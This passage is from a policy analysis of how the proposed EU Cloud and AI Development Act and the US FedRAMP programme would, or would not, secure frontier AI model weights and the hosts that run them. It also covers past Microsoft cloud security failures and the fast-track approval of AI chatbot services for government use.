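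This lets officials check the auditor's work, but a host that receives a negative opinion can try another auditor. Its application must contain a positive opinion, and the rules on recognition and audits do not require the host to disclose an earlier failure. The public register would show revocations for five years, but it would not list failed audits.

An authority could revoke recognition if the host supplied false or misleading information, deliberately or through negligence. It would also have to reconsider recognition when the host or auditor reported a material change, such as a takeover. If a host stopped meeting a criterion without reporting it, the Act would rely on the annual review and on the authority's powers to inspect premises, order an end to the infringement and impose fines. Member states would set the penalties, and customers could claim compensation. Only the authority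 in the host's home country could enforce the rules. Other authorities and the Commission could ask it to investigate, and it would have two months to answer. For American companies with their European headquarters in Ireland, this would probably be the Irish authority.

### The example host at level 2

Suppose the government has assigned the public authority's case files to level 2. The host is the European subsidiary of an American cloud company. The developer, also American, sells the model through its own European subsidiary. The authority buys from that subsidiary, which makes it the provider under audit and the host its subcontractor. Many of the criteria apply to both, so the audit covers more of the developer than a certificate for the host alone would.

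Applying the sovereignty levels to a model host assumes that a hosted model is a cloud service. Under the definition the Act borrows from NIS2, a cloud service gives remote access to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources. A hosted model probably fits this definition. But the procurement duty mentions only cloud services, while the articles on award criteria and joint purchasing also mention AI systems. A developer could therefore argue that it sells an AI system and needs no sovereignty level.

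If the Act does apply, clauses (a) and (b) require both companies to be established in the EU and to keep the infrastructure, assets and staff for the service there. The auditor would check company registers, leases, payroll records and a list of street addresses, including those for backup sites and log storage. Both subsidiaries could pass, but neither could rely on engineers at its American headquarters, who may know the system best. Clause (h) adds that all technical support must start and take place in the EU.

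Clause (c) keeps customer data in the EU, including metadata and telemetry, the automatic records of how a service runs and how people use it. Clause (d) lets the authority ask for screened staff or EU citizens, and clause (e) requires the "substantial" security certificate. Clause (f) bans using data generated by the service to train an AI system operated by a foreign company, so the American parent could not train its next model on the officials' use of this one. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026), a critique for the think tank Open Future, points out that the ban does not explicitly cover all customer data or expressly restrict a provider's own training within the EU.

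Clause (g) determines whether a foreign-owned company can pass. The subsidiaries need legal, technical and organisational measures that prevent foreign states and companies, including their own parents, from reaching customer data or disrupting the service. The parents must also be unable to make them enforce American sanctions or similar measures. Annex III requires proof that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request. A subsidiary whose parent can replace its directors would find this hard to prove. A storage service could come close to meeting this requirement by letting the customer hold the encryption keys, but a model normally has to process queries unencrypted.

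Critics of the level 2 rules disagree about whether they would exclude American providers. Irion thinks the rules leave room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements involving the large American providers. Peters (2026) writes in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, a press release for the technology lobby CCIA Europe, that no international provider could satisfy the framework. Either could be right, because the text does not say how much proof is enough, and auditors and national authorities would have to decide that case by case.

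Clause (i) requires a full inventory of the software, audits of security-relevant foreign code, and a plan for replacing foreign software if the supplier fails or the supplier's government restricts it. The provider must also block remote features that could disrupt the service, including during updates. If the model counts as software, the developer's headquarters could not keep a remote off switch. A code audit would reveal little about the model, whose behaviour comes mainly from the weights. Clause (i) also requires a guarantee that the parent's home country does not make companies report unexploited software flaws to its authorities. Clause (j) requires similar controls on open-source software. Clause (k), which covers separating a European parent from its foreign subsidiaries, would not affect this host.

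None of the eleven clauses limits how many people can copy the weights or how fast data can leave the machines. The auditor may ask for access logs as evidence of who reached customer data, but the Act does not say how long the host must keep them. It does require the host to keep an up-to-date record of each foreign request for data or disruption and the response to it. The clauses give outside evaluators no access to the model. The closest they come is a request for model cards, short documents in which the developer describes the model and its training sources.

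### Are the weights customer data?

Several of the strongest clauses protect only "customer data". Annex III defines a customer as a public body that has a contract or other legally binding arrangement to use the cloud service. Customer data is roughly the data that body controls and either puts into the service or produces by using it, along with records of its use.

| Arrangement | Do the weights count as customer data? |
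|---|---|
| The developer rents infrastructure from the host | No, because the developer is not a public body |
| The authority buys a finished AI service | No, because the developer controls the weights; the case files, queries and answers do count |
| The authority rents infrastructure and loads a model itself | Probably, because the authority controls what it put there |
| The developer adapts a model for the authority | It depends on who controls the adapted weights under the contract |

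The first answer is the opposite of the one under the EUCS draft, which treats a developer's weights as customer data when the developer rents from a separate host. The proposed Act would protect the weights mainly when a public authority controls the model. That is probably the less common arrangement for frontier models, since their developers seldom hand over the weights.

An auditor might read "customer data" more broadly. The definition applies only to Annex III and is worded as what the term "could mean", and the annex's list of evidence is only indicative. But the auditor would find it hard to fail a paying client on a reading that goes beyond the text.

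The weights may also count as "assets", which include the software needed to run the service and must stay in the EU. That would prevent the developer from serving the authority from a copy in Virginia, but not from keeping copies there for other customers.

### No hardware criteria, and a modest security certificate

Annex II excludes hardware from the sovereignty criteria, so they cover where a server is located but not who designed it or supplies its parts. Without this exclusion, probably no host of frontier AI would qualify for level 3 or 4, because nearly all the chips that run these models come from companies outside Europe.

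The exclusion of hardware means that a level 4 host, with European owners, staff and software, could still lose its supply of new chips or spare parts through a foreign export ban. It also leaves some of the best protections for model weights, such as hardware limits on outgoing data, out of the sovereignty audit. Confidential computing would be a particular gap, because a host that used it to keep foreigners away from the data would rely on a chip maker that is usually foreign. Irion recommends extending the assessment to critical hardware. The Commission instead relies on the supply-chain rules in its revision of the Cybersecurity Act and on a small bonus in public tenders, where European added value, including European hardware, could earn a bidder a suggested maximum of 15 points out of 120.

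Levels 2 and 3 require only a "substantial" security certificate, which assumes attackers with limited skills and resources. In RAND's terms, "substantial" is probably closest to SL2, the second of five levels. A level 3 host would therefore have to resist a foreign government's legal demands without having to prove that it could withstand hacking by the same government. A state that wanted the weights and could not get them through a court would have good reason to try stealing them. The low security requirement is odd because the proposal's recitals expect levels 3 and 4 to be suitable for EU classified information.

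One practical argument for the lower grade is that few hosts may hold a "high" certificate at first, and the Act sets only a minimum. But even "substantial" has no settled meaning yet, because EUCS does not exist, though the Commission says work on it will resume. Until EUCS exists, the host can use a national scheme. Where there is none, Annex II requires the "highest cybersecurity standards under applicable Union law", while Annex III requires the highest standards "available on the market".

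### Misuse monitoring and foreign testers

Some sovereignty requirements would make a model harder to supervise. Many developers check customers' queries for signs of misuse, such as attempts to plan a cyberattack. Level 2 would prevent a foreign developer's headquarters from doing this for European public customers. Clause (c) lets telemetry leave the EU if the authority explicitly requires it, but under clause (f), data generated by using the service may not leave "in any case". Telemetry is generated by use, so the exception may have no effect. Annex III also calls for contracts that limit processing to delivery of the service and exclude any "secondary purpose", which an auditor might take to include misuse monitoring.

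The developer could still monitor from inside the EU, using European staff and software that flags suspicious queries. It could no longer compare European records with those from elsewhere, which matters when an attacker spreads a task over accounts in several regions. Its parent also could not train the flagging software on the queries it caught. For an office that summarises case files, these losses seem tolerable, because the most likely misuse involves a stolen password and would show up in local logs. They would be more serious if the EU extended the rules to banks and energy companies, which have far more users. An exception for security alerts that contain no case-file text would remove much of the problem.

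The Act leaves room for foreign institutes to test models. Suppose the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wants to examine the developer's model. Clause (g) bars foreign access to customer data, but the institute can test a separate copy with its own questions, without seeing any case files. The weights are usually not customer data either, so the clause does not protect them, but it also would not stop the developer from giving them to the institute.

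The conflict is greater when the evaluator needs access to the live service. After a serious failure, a tester would want to read the queries that led to it, but a foreign government body could not. If an authority had its own adapted model, the weights might count as customer data, and the same restriction would then apply to them. At level 3, the host must also be able to show that only EU citizens can reach the service's systems and data, which would keep a British evaluator out of the data centre even if the Commission had approved the United Kingdom. An EU institution could do these tests if it had enough people with the right skills.

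### Who may switch the model off?

On 12 June 2026, nine days after the Commission published its proposal, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode in an analysis of US arrangements for government access to models before release.

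If the authority in the example had relied on one of those models, a decision in Washington could have stopped its case-file service for 19 days. The Commission wants to prevent such interruptions, and the proposal's recitals list embargoes and sanctions among the risks of dependence. At level 2, the weights would sit on European machines run by European staff, and the American parent could not shut the model down remotely. The subsidiary would have to keep the service running, and the parent might have to choose between breaking US law and breaking its commitments in Europe. A cautious developer could avoid that choice by not offering its newest models at level 2.

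If the developer itself found, a week after release, that the model gives usable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, it would want to withdraw the model everywhere at once. But clause (g) requires measures against disruption by any company established outside the EU, which includes the developer's own headquarters. The part of the clause on disruption has no exception for safety or anything else, although the part on sanctions and embargoes exempts measures that are legitimate under EU or national law.

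The European subsidiary could still stop the service itself because it is not a foreign company, and this is probably the practical solution. It would have to decide independently, even though much of the evidence would come from its parent company, whose instructions it must be able to refuse.

The Commission has good reason not to accept every withdrawal that a foreign government or company describes as a safety measure, because outsiders may be unable to check the claim and a government could present a trade restriction as a precaution. But a danger that justifies withdrawing a model does so no matter who discovers it. An EU body could confirm foreign withdrawals, and the EU's AI Act already allows the Commission to order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Cloud and AI Development Act would need to connect that power to level 2 and make the procedure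 fast. In the June case, a three-week procedure would have ended after the models were available again.

### Positions and progress

The American technology industry wants the sovereignty framework rewritten. Its lobby group CCIA Europe calls levels 3 and 4 "closed-market requirements" and argues that neither the EU itself nor any major technology-producing country meets the conditions for an approved foreign country. It wants "verifiable technical security criteria" instead of rules based on origin. Such criteria would protect model weights better, although CCIA Europe's members also have a commercial interest in the change. In October, *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag* (Peters, 2026) publicised a study for the same lobby that put the cost at six times the Commission's estimate. Lawfare agrees that the Act is aimed at the American companies' position in Europe,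 which it calls oligopolistic.

European telecoms operators, which both buy and sell cloud services, support the proposal with reservations. Their association, Connect Europe (2026), welcomes common sovereignty criteria and using public demand to support European suppliers, but asks for requirements that are "ambitious but proportionate". According to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans*, the association is wary of making sovereignty requirements mandatory for private operators of critical services.

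Irion mainly objects that the levels may become a ceiling instead of a minimum. Only activities that preserve public order go through the risk assessment that leads to level 2 or above, so an authority with ordinary but sensitive files might have no legal basis for demanding more than level 1. It could still buy a level 2 service, because such a service also meets level 1, but it might not be able to exclude cheaper level 1 bidders from the tender. Irion would remove the public-order threshold, or at least define it broadly. A ceiling on sovereignty would not necessarily limit security, and an authority could probably still write specific protections for model weights into its contract.

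Parliament and the Council of member state governments must both approve the law, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) reported on 11 November that Parliament had presented a report on the proposal. Connect Europe supports the general direction of that draft, but not its extension to private critical operators. Digital ministers met in Ireland in October, but there is no sign yet of an agreed Council position. EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, still listed the proposal as in progress on 18 November. It found that several European stakeholders were in favour, while others, mostly non-European, were worried about discrimination.

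### The Act under the five tests

The Act's main strength is that it would make recognition a legal condition for selling to public customers throughout the EU, whereas under EUCS that depends on other laws and individual buyers. A developer that sells only to private companies could ignore the Act for now. The Commission could later use a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, to require private operators in critical sectors to assess their cloud services and reduce the risks.

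The exceptions may matter more for frontier AI than for ordinary storage. An authority may buy an unrecognised service if no adequate recognised alternative exists, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. When only a few companies make the most capable models, an official who wants one can reasonably argue that nothing comparable is available. Developers who expect authorities to use that argument have less reason to seek recognition.

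The Act can bring both developer and host into one audit, but it leaves most model weights outside "customer data" and has no provisions on evaluation access. The Commission could fill some of these gaps, because it may amend Annexes II and III by delegated act and must review them at least every 18 months. Critics might then object that weight security does not belong in a sovereignty law, which would be the reverse of the EUCS dispute. The Commission could reasonably reply that the recitals already list espionage, data exfiltration and technology leakage among the risks to public order.

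An auditor can check many of the location, citizenship and ownership criteria, for example by comparing payroll records with passports and tracing every shareholder with at least 5% of the capital or votes. It is harder to check that foreign access is "prevented", or that a level 1 host meets "state-of-the-art" standards. The law firm Covington writes on its blog, Inside Global Tech, that national risk assessments could lead member states to assign different levels to similar activities, and that authorities may put off moving to the cloud until the assessments are finished.

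The ten-year rule and the ban on contingent fees give the auditor some independence. But the auditor needs an unusual mix of skills, because one audit covers source code, data flows and corporate control. Unlike ENISA's May 2023 draft, the new proposal has the auditor judge foreign control first. This includes deciding whether loans or long supply contracts give a foreign company as much influence as shares would. That is a real possibility for a European host that built its data centre with an American developer's money. National authorities can correct a lenient auditor if they have staff who can understand the audit file.

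The powers to fine hosts and revoke their recognition are still only proposed, and revocation might not end an existing contract. The article on public procurement requires public bodies to "use" recognised services at level 1, but only to "procure" them at levels 2 to 4. This may be a drafting slip, since the wording in the Commission's explanatory memorandum is "procure and use". If the narrower wording became law, a host could lose its level 2 recognition the day after signing a contract and keep the public authority as a customer until the contract ended.

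## FedRAMP: what US government cloud certification has and has not enforced

Both European schemes are still drafts, but the United States has certified cloud services since 2011 under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). Much of the public evidence on how officials respond when a large host falls short of the requirements comes from three episodes, all involving Microsoft. FedRAMP rewrote its rules in 2026, which fixed some old problems but gave providers more freedom to define their own logging.

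### From assessment to agency decision

FedRAMP exists to protect federal information. Before it, each agency vetted cloud services separately, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same requirements differently. According to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, the Obama administration wanted a single assessment that many agencies could use. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's purchasing, runs the programme. Congress put it into law in December 2022, but the Act's provisions will lapse in December 2027 unless Congress renews them (FedRAMP, 2022).

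Until this year, FedRAMP's requirements depended on a service's impact level (Low, Moderate or High), which reflected how much harm it would do if the service's information were leaked, corrupted or lost. Each level had a baseline, a standard list of controls from SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls maintained by the US standards agency NIST. Some controls leave details blank, such as how long to keep audit records. FedRAMP used to fill in many of these blanks itself, so that every provider had the same minimum.

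The provider hires and pays an assessor that FedRAMP recognises, and FedRAMP staff then review the results. Even if FedRAMP approves the service, each agency must still judge the remaining risk and sign its own authorisation to operate. On the older "agency path", an agency reviews and authorises the service first, and FedRAMP examines the file later, when the agency may already depend on the service.

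The 2022 law requires agencies to check whether a service already has FedRAMP approval and, where practicable, to reuse the existing assessment. That assessment "shall be presumed adequate" for an agency's own decision (Justia, *2023 U.S. Code*, 2023). Agencies may still add security requirements where necessary, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FY2023 NDAA Makes Notable Changes to FedRAMP Program* (2023). An agency could therefore demand extra protection for model weights, but it would have to justify the demand and pay someone to check that the protection is in place. The presumption also allows one agency's mistake to spread to many others.

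### The 2026 rules

In June, FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026, which brought together requirements that had been scattered across guidance documents and FAQs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The rules also changed the name of FedRAMP's approval from "authorization" to "certification" because, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people thought an authorization meant that the whole government had accepted the risk.

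FedRAMP has two types of certification. The older one, Rev5, relies mainly on documented plans and the NIST controls. The newer one, 20x, relies mainly on measured outcomes, written as short statements called Key Security Indicators. For example, one indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) calls for the provider to keep reviewing whether its security training is effective. The provider chooses how to achieve and measure each outcome.

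Four classes replace the impact levels. The table shows the 20x version, based on FedRAMP's certification rules (2026) and July update (2026).

| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces | "FedRAMP Ready", an entry-level listing | Low | Moderate | High |
| Assessment needed to apply | Recent one under another framework | By a recognised assessor, in the past 3 months | As Class B | As Class B |
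| Automated checks per indicator | Optional | 1, recommended | 2, required | 4, required |
| History of results | Optional | Recommended | 6 months | 18 months |
| Applications | Since August 2026 | Since August 2026 | Since August 2026 | Pilot planned for late 2026 |

For Class A, a provider can use a SOC 2 report, a common type of private audit, and then address a short list of FedRAMP's own rules. Once it has a federal customer, it has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class. An AI company could therefore serve an agency for about a year while relying mainly on a private audit.

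The rules have applied to new 20x certificates since 4 July. FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026* makes them mandatory for everyone from 1 January 2027, though some requirements have separate deadlines. FedRAMP will take no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, but existing Rev5 certificates will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

The main arguments for 20x are faster approval and more current evidence. A written security plan describes a system as it was, or was meant to be, when the plan was written. An automated check can find an unprotected administrator account the next morning, while an annual assessment might miss it for months. FedRAMP promises "clearer, more measurable, and more reusable evidence" in *Propelling Change* (2026), and GSA (2025) expected approval times to fall "from months to a few weeks". FedRAMP also needs methods that take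 less staff time. Its director, Pete Waterman, said in Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of 'top-tier' services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025) that the programme's $22 million budget had been halved and its headcount had fallen from 80 to 28.

The main concern is that providers now define much of what they are measured against. FedRAMP has removed most of the values it used to fill in for the blanks in the NIST controls, and wants providers to "compete based on quality and customer experience" instead of adopting its figures. Competition may well improve what customers can see, such as reports and dashboards, but it is less likely to make providers keep logs longer when nobody looks at them until after a theft.

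Under FedRAMP's guidance, assessors must check whether the provider did what it documented and whether this produces the intended results, by looking at the running service as well as the paperwork. Hundreds of rules apply alongside the indicators. Under the definitions in FedRAMP (2026), a rule with the word MUST is absolute, and a provider that breaks it can lose its certificate. A provider may depart from a SHOULD rule if it has a good reason and explains it.

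### What providers must log and share

Five 20x indicators cover monitoring and logging. FedRAMP's *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026) requires the provider to maintain its own list of the resources and "event types that will be logged, monitored, and audited". The provider must also have a system for "centralized, tamper-resistant logging of events, activities, and changes". Another indicator reads, in full, "Logs are persistently reviewed and audited."

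As in the EUCS draft, the provider decides what to log, so an assessor would struggle to fail a provider that logged no reads of the model weights. The word "persistently" adds little, because FedRAMP's definition allows irregular activity and interruptions if they are intentional and documented. The five indicators set no retention period and give customers no right to see the logs. None of the five is on the mandatory list for Class A, which includes only a separate indicator on logging changes.

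The rules on sharing evidence are stricter. FedRAMP's *Certification Data Sharing* (2026) requires most providers to keep their certification evidence in a "trust center", an online repository that "MUST provide documented programmatic access to all FedRAMP Certification Data". An agency can therefore use its own software to fetch the latest results and shouldn't have to request manual approval each time. Providers must always give access to FedRAMP and to agencies already using the service, but they may refuse potential customers.

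Even agencies are not guaranteed access to a provider's security evidence. Providers "SHOULD supply access to the FedRAMP Certification Package with agencies upon request", so they may refuse if they can justify it, although they must notify FedRAMP of a refusal within five business days. FedRAMP also requires trust centres to keep summaries of who accessed the evidence for at least six months, but its logging indicators set no minimum retention period for records of who accessed the cloud service itself.

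The evidence concerns the security of the service. These rules wouldn't help an outside evaluator test the model for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators aren't entitled to the evidence and it doesn't include access to the model.

### The 2023 email theft and the premium log

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese state got into the email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an inquiry by officials and outside experts, concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred".

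The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had intended to retire in March 2021. Microsoft used such keys to sign tokens, which show that a user has logged in, so the hackers could use the key to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work for government and business accounts too. The Board reported that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key, partly because it lacked the necessary logs.

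The State Department detected the intrusion on 15 June. Its security staff had written an alert that used MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. Microsoft provided that log only with a premium licence, which the department had bought, so an agency on a cheaper plan could not have set up the same alert. Microsoft identified the other 21 organisations only after the State Department contacted it.

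The hackers had broken into GCC, a Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had authorised. This was mainly a gap in the requirements, since the Board found that government compliance rules did not "consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". A stricter assessor might have found the old key, but might not have had a rule under which to fail Microsoft for it.

The Board wanted hosts to log every access to customers' business data, including access by their own staff, and to let customers see the logs free of charge. Hosts would keep these logs for at least six months by default. For signing keys and similar secrets, they would keep access logs while the key was in use and for at least two years after it expired. The Board asked FedRAMP to strengthen its minimum logging standard and require free access to logs for customers. By the time of the report, Microsoft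 had stopped reserving its detailed logs for premium customers.

The 20x logging indicators adopted two years later include neither the free access nor the retention periods. FedRAMP came closer to adopting another recommendation, for special reviews of services after serious events. Under the 2026 rules, it can write a new report on any certified service at any time, and the provider must add the report to its evidence within two weeks. Other agencies could then read FedRAMP's criticism, if FedRAMP has enough staff to write the reports.

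The same kind of attack could expose model weights. Someone who stole a host's signing key could pose as the developer's administrator, and the host's records would show an authorised user opening the weight files. The developer would be more likely than the host to notice that none of its employees had reason to open them then, but it would need sufficiently detailed logs promptly. If a certificate only requires the host to keep logs, they would help investigators afterwards, but the developer might not learn of the theft in time to stop the transfer.

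### GCC High: approval despite the reviewers

Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) holds some of the government's most sensitive unclassified information. ProPublica traced the service's approval through internal FedRAMP documents and interviews with seven current and former officials and contractors. The Justice Department authorised GCC High through the agency path in early 2020 and sent the file to FedRAMP that April.

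FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data travelled within the service and where Microsoft encrypted and decrypted it. The request was reasonable because data is exposed wherever it's unencrypted. Reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such detail. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left these details out. Over three years, FedRAMP spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with the company, but never got the detail it wanted, even for the first product, the email service.

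Microsoft disputes the implication that it was hiding something. Its main representative in the talks, John Bergin, told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so "there was always something missing". The company says it provided comprehensive documentation and fixed problems where possible. There may be some truth in both accounts. A requirement can be checked only if it specifies a format and level of detail, and FedRAMP seems to have specified neither at first, although it later gave Microsoft a template.

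In October 2023, after the email theft, FedRAMP ended the review and told Microsoft to start again if it wanted approval, so for a time the programme did refuse one of the world's largest hosts. Bergin asked the Justice Department to press for approval, and the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, took Microsoft's side at a meeting that December. Rogers had approved the service in 2020 and would have been open to criticism if FedRAMP had rejected it. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says the hiring had no connection to the approval.

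FedRAMP's new director, Waterman, reopened the review of Microsoft's GCC High in 2024 with a different team. The team finished reviewing only two of the service's many products and found fundamental problems in how Microsoft looked for and fixed vulnerabilities. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless authorised the service on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report warning agencies about the unknown risks. According to the reviewers' summary, the main reason was that a refusal would affect several agencies that already relied on the service.

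The decision had some justification. Moving the Justice Department and other agencies to another service would have been expensive and risky, and the alternative may have been old government servers with worse security. But the agencies depended on the service because the rules let them use it while FedRAMP was still reviewing it. Defence contractors had also adopted it, although the Pentagon required them to use products that met FedRAMP standards. A refusal in the summer of 2020 would have affected far fewer customers than one in 2024.

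A popular AI service could become just as hard to refuse, and probably more quickly. If the public authority in the running example were a federal agency that had used a model to summarise case files for two years, it would have rewritten its procedures around the model and perhaps reassigned the staff who used to do the work. A review of how the host protects the model's weights needs to finish before the agency comes to depend on the model this way.

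### Engineers in China and their escorts

In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. Department rules allowed only US citizens or permanent residents to handle sensitive data, so American "digital escorts" with security clearances supervised the engineers' work. ProPublica found that many escorts lacked the technical skill to judge what the engineers were doing. Microsoft said it monitored the sessions closely and had other safeguards.

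This was a Defense Department approval, and the citizenship requirement was one of the rules the department adds to FedRAMP's. Both programmes rely on assessors whom the provider pays, and Microsoft used the same company, Kratos, for both. The case also involves FedRAMP more directly, because Microsoft told ProPublica that it had used a similar escort arrangement in GCC. ProPublica later reported that the arrangement extended to GCC High, despite the Justice Department's ban on foreign IT staff.

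Nobody in the approval process stopped the practice. Microsoft's 125-page security plan of February 2025 said that screened staff would escort "non-screened personnel", but not that these people might be foreigners working in China. The Defense Department's IT agency accepted the plan. Microsoft says Kratos watched demonstrations of the escort process, but Kratos would not tell ProPublica whether its assessors knew that some of the engineers were abroad. The term "non-screened" was vague but literally true, so an assessor who checked only for accuracy could pass the plan. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

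The episode also tests in practice the rule in ENISA's 2023 draft on supervising unassessed staff in real time. Supervisors can properly supervise this work only if they understand the commands. An escort who watched an engineer start a backup might not notice that it included the weight files and was going to the wrong place. The rule would be stronger if it required supervisors to show that they could do the supervised work themselves.

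Within days of the story's publication, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the department's systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review, and that September the Pentagon banned the practice for all technology vendors, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). The Pentagon imposed this sanction as a customer, under political pressure, after journalists had found what the approval process missed. Microsoft had to change how it staffed its service but remained a supplier.

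### The fast track for chatbots

In August 2025, FedRAMP began prioritizing "conversational AI engines" for routine use by federal workers (FedRAMP, 2025). To qualify, a provider needed demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. It also had to offer business features such as single sign-on, be on GSA's purchasing schedule, and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. GSA's *AI in action* (2025) adds that AI providers would no longer need an agency sponsor before entering the process.

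ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot for organisations, was the first service on the list. OpenAI planned to complete authorisation at the Low level by early November, but in December GSA still expected the first three fast-track approvals in January. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced authorisation at the Moderate level for ChatGPT Enterprise and for the interface through which other software uses its models. Agencies could now use OpenAI's most powerful models, including GPT-5.5.

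The fast track does include one criterion about models. The provider must guarantee that "any model information from training on customer data" stays in the customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise. This is a sensible rule, because if an agency adapts a model with its own case files, the adapted weights could reveal some of what the files contain. The rule doesn't cover theft of the underlying model, and none of the criteria addresses whether anyone has tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

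Moderate is also a modest level of security for a frontier model, because even FedRAMP High is only one of RAND's many measures for SL4. Low and Moderate are intended for information whose loss would do limited and serious harm, respectively, which may describe an agency's routine drafts. FedRAMP sets the level by the value of the government's information, even though the model's weights might be worth far more to a foreign intelligence service than anything the agency types into the chatbot.

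### Does the certificate protect the commercial copy of the weights?

FedRAMP certification mostly doesn't protect copies of a model's weights held outside the certified service. Suppose a federal agency uses a certified service in a separate government environment, while the developer serves the same model to businesses from another cluster. The same terabyte of weights is then stored in at least two places, and a thief could steal it from the commercial cluster without breaching the government environment.

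FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) tells providers to include in the assessment everything likely to handle "federal customer data" or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. FedRAMP defines that term as one that "ONLY ever refers to data owned by federal agency customers". Model weights belong to the developer, so they are not federal customer data. The machines that run the government copy of the model are still in scope because they process the agency's case files. The commercial cluster normally isn't, since it never receives those files.

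| Copy of the weights | In scope? | Would FedRAMP have to hear of a theft? |
|---|---|---|
| In the government environment | Yes, because it processes agency data | Only if the theft affected, or was likely to affect, agency data |
| In the commercial cluster | No, unless a shared system could affect agency data | Same condition, which would rarely apply |
| On a researcher's laptop | Probably not | Almost certainly not |
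| An agency's own adapted version | Yes | Probably, if the weights belong to the agency or reveal its data |

Even for the government copy of a model, FedRAMP's reporting rule may not cover theft of the weights. The rule requires providers to report incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. A thief who could read the weights might well have been able to read agency data too, and a cautious developer would report that. But if an insider copied only the weights and the logs showed no access to agency data, the developer could reasonably conclude that it did not have to report the theft. An agency could close this gap by contract, since FedRAMP notes that individual contracts may require providers to protect additional data.

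Certification could give the commercial copy of a model some protection through systems it shares with the government copy. If both environments use the same administrator login system or the same process for installing software, a break-in there could affect agency data, so the shared system belongs in the assessment. Fixing a weakness in it would also help protect the commercial copy. OpenAI wants to narrow the gap between its government and commercial products, which may increase the number of shared systems. However, the provider draws the assessment boundary, and each system left outside it is one less to check. FedRAMP's rules explicitly help providers draw boundaries "narrowly enough to avoid unnecessary review". That makes sense for protecting federal data and keeping costs down, but it makes the certificate a weak tool for protecting the model.

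### How far FedRAMP binds a host

FedRAMP has a stronger legal condition behind it than EUCS, because access to a very large customer, the federal government, depends on it in practice. The Pentagon's requirement for its contractors extends that pressure to private companies, and a January 2025 US export rule made FedRAMP High a condition for some hosts abroad. But GCC High shows that an agency could get around the condition for years by signing its own authorisation. The 20x route closes part of this gap because FedRAMP issues the certificate directly, so no agency sponsor has a decision to defend. A developer that doesn't want federal business can ignore the programme.

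For the reasons above, FedRAMP's scope is poorly suited to securing model weights and unsuited to providing access for evaluations. Congress or the White House could change this without creating a new scheme, by adding model weights to the information that frontier AI providers must protect and report on. But FedRAMP's legal mandate concerns the government's use of cloud services, so a rule covering the copy of a model that serves commercial customers would need another justification. One possible justification is that an agency can't trust a model's answers if attackers might have tampered with the master copy from which the developer installs it.

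The 2026 rules make some things much easier to check, because a deadline for reporting a refusal of access or a requirement for four automated checks needs little interpretation. The logging indicators are much vaguer, and even a perfect automated check only shows that the provider meets a target it chose. FedRAMP could set a few fixed minimums, such as the Board's six months for access logs, and keep the rest of the 20x approach.

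FedRAMP makes the final assessment itself, which is an advantage over schemes in which a paid assessor issues the certificate. In the GCC High case, two of Microsoft's assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't get the information they needed, according to a former reviewer. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet. FedRAMP's staff therefore had the knowledge and the formal power to refuse, but they lacked support from the agencies using the product. The programme has since lost most of its staff. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. Many of those agencies also lack the staff for a thorough review.

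Few sanctions against the largest cloud providers are on record. There is no public sign that FedRAMP suspended GCC after the email theft. In the GCC High case, it put the assessor, Kratos, on a corrective action plan, which can lead to loss of recognition, but Microsoft still received its authorisation. The Justice Department has gone further by prosecuting alleged false statements. In December 2025 it announced the indictment of a former employee of the consulting company Accenture, who prosecutors allege misled agencies about a cloud platform's compliance with FedRAMP and hid its defects from assessors. The defendant has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Accenture.

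Fraud law gives a provider a reason to describe its security honestly, but not necessarily to improve it. Under the 2026 rules, a provider can list a weakness it doesn't intend to fix as accepted, where its customers can read it. An agency that objects can choose another provider. That works best before the agency depends on the service, but in the GCC High case, the largest early customer pressed FedRAMP to approve the service.

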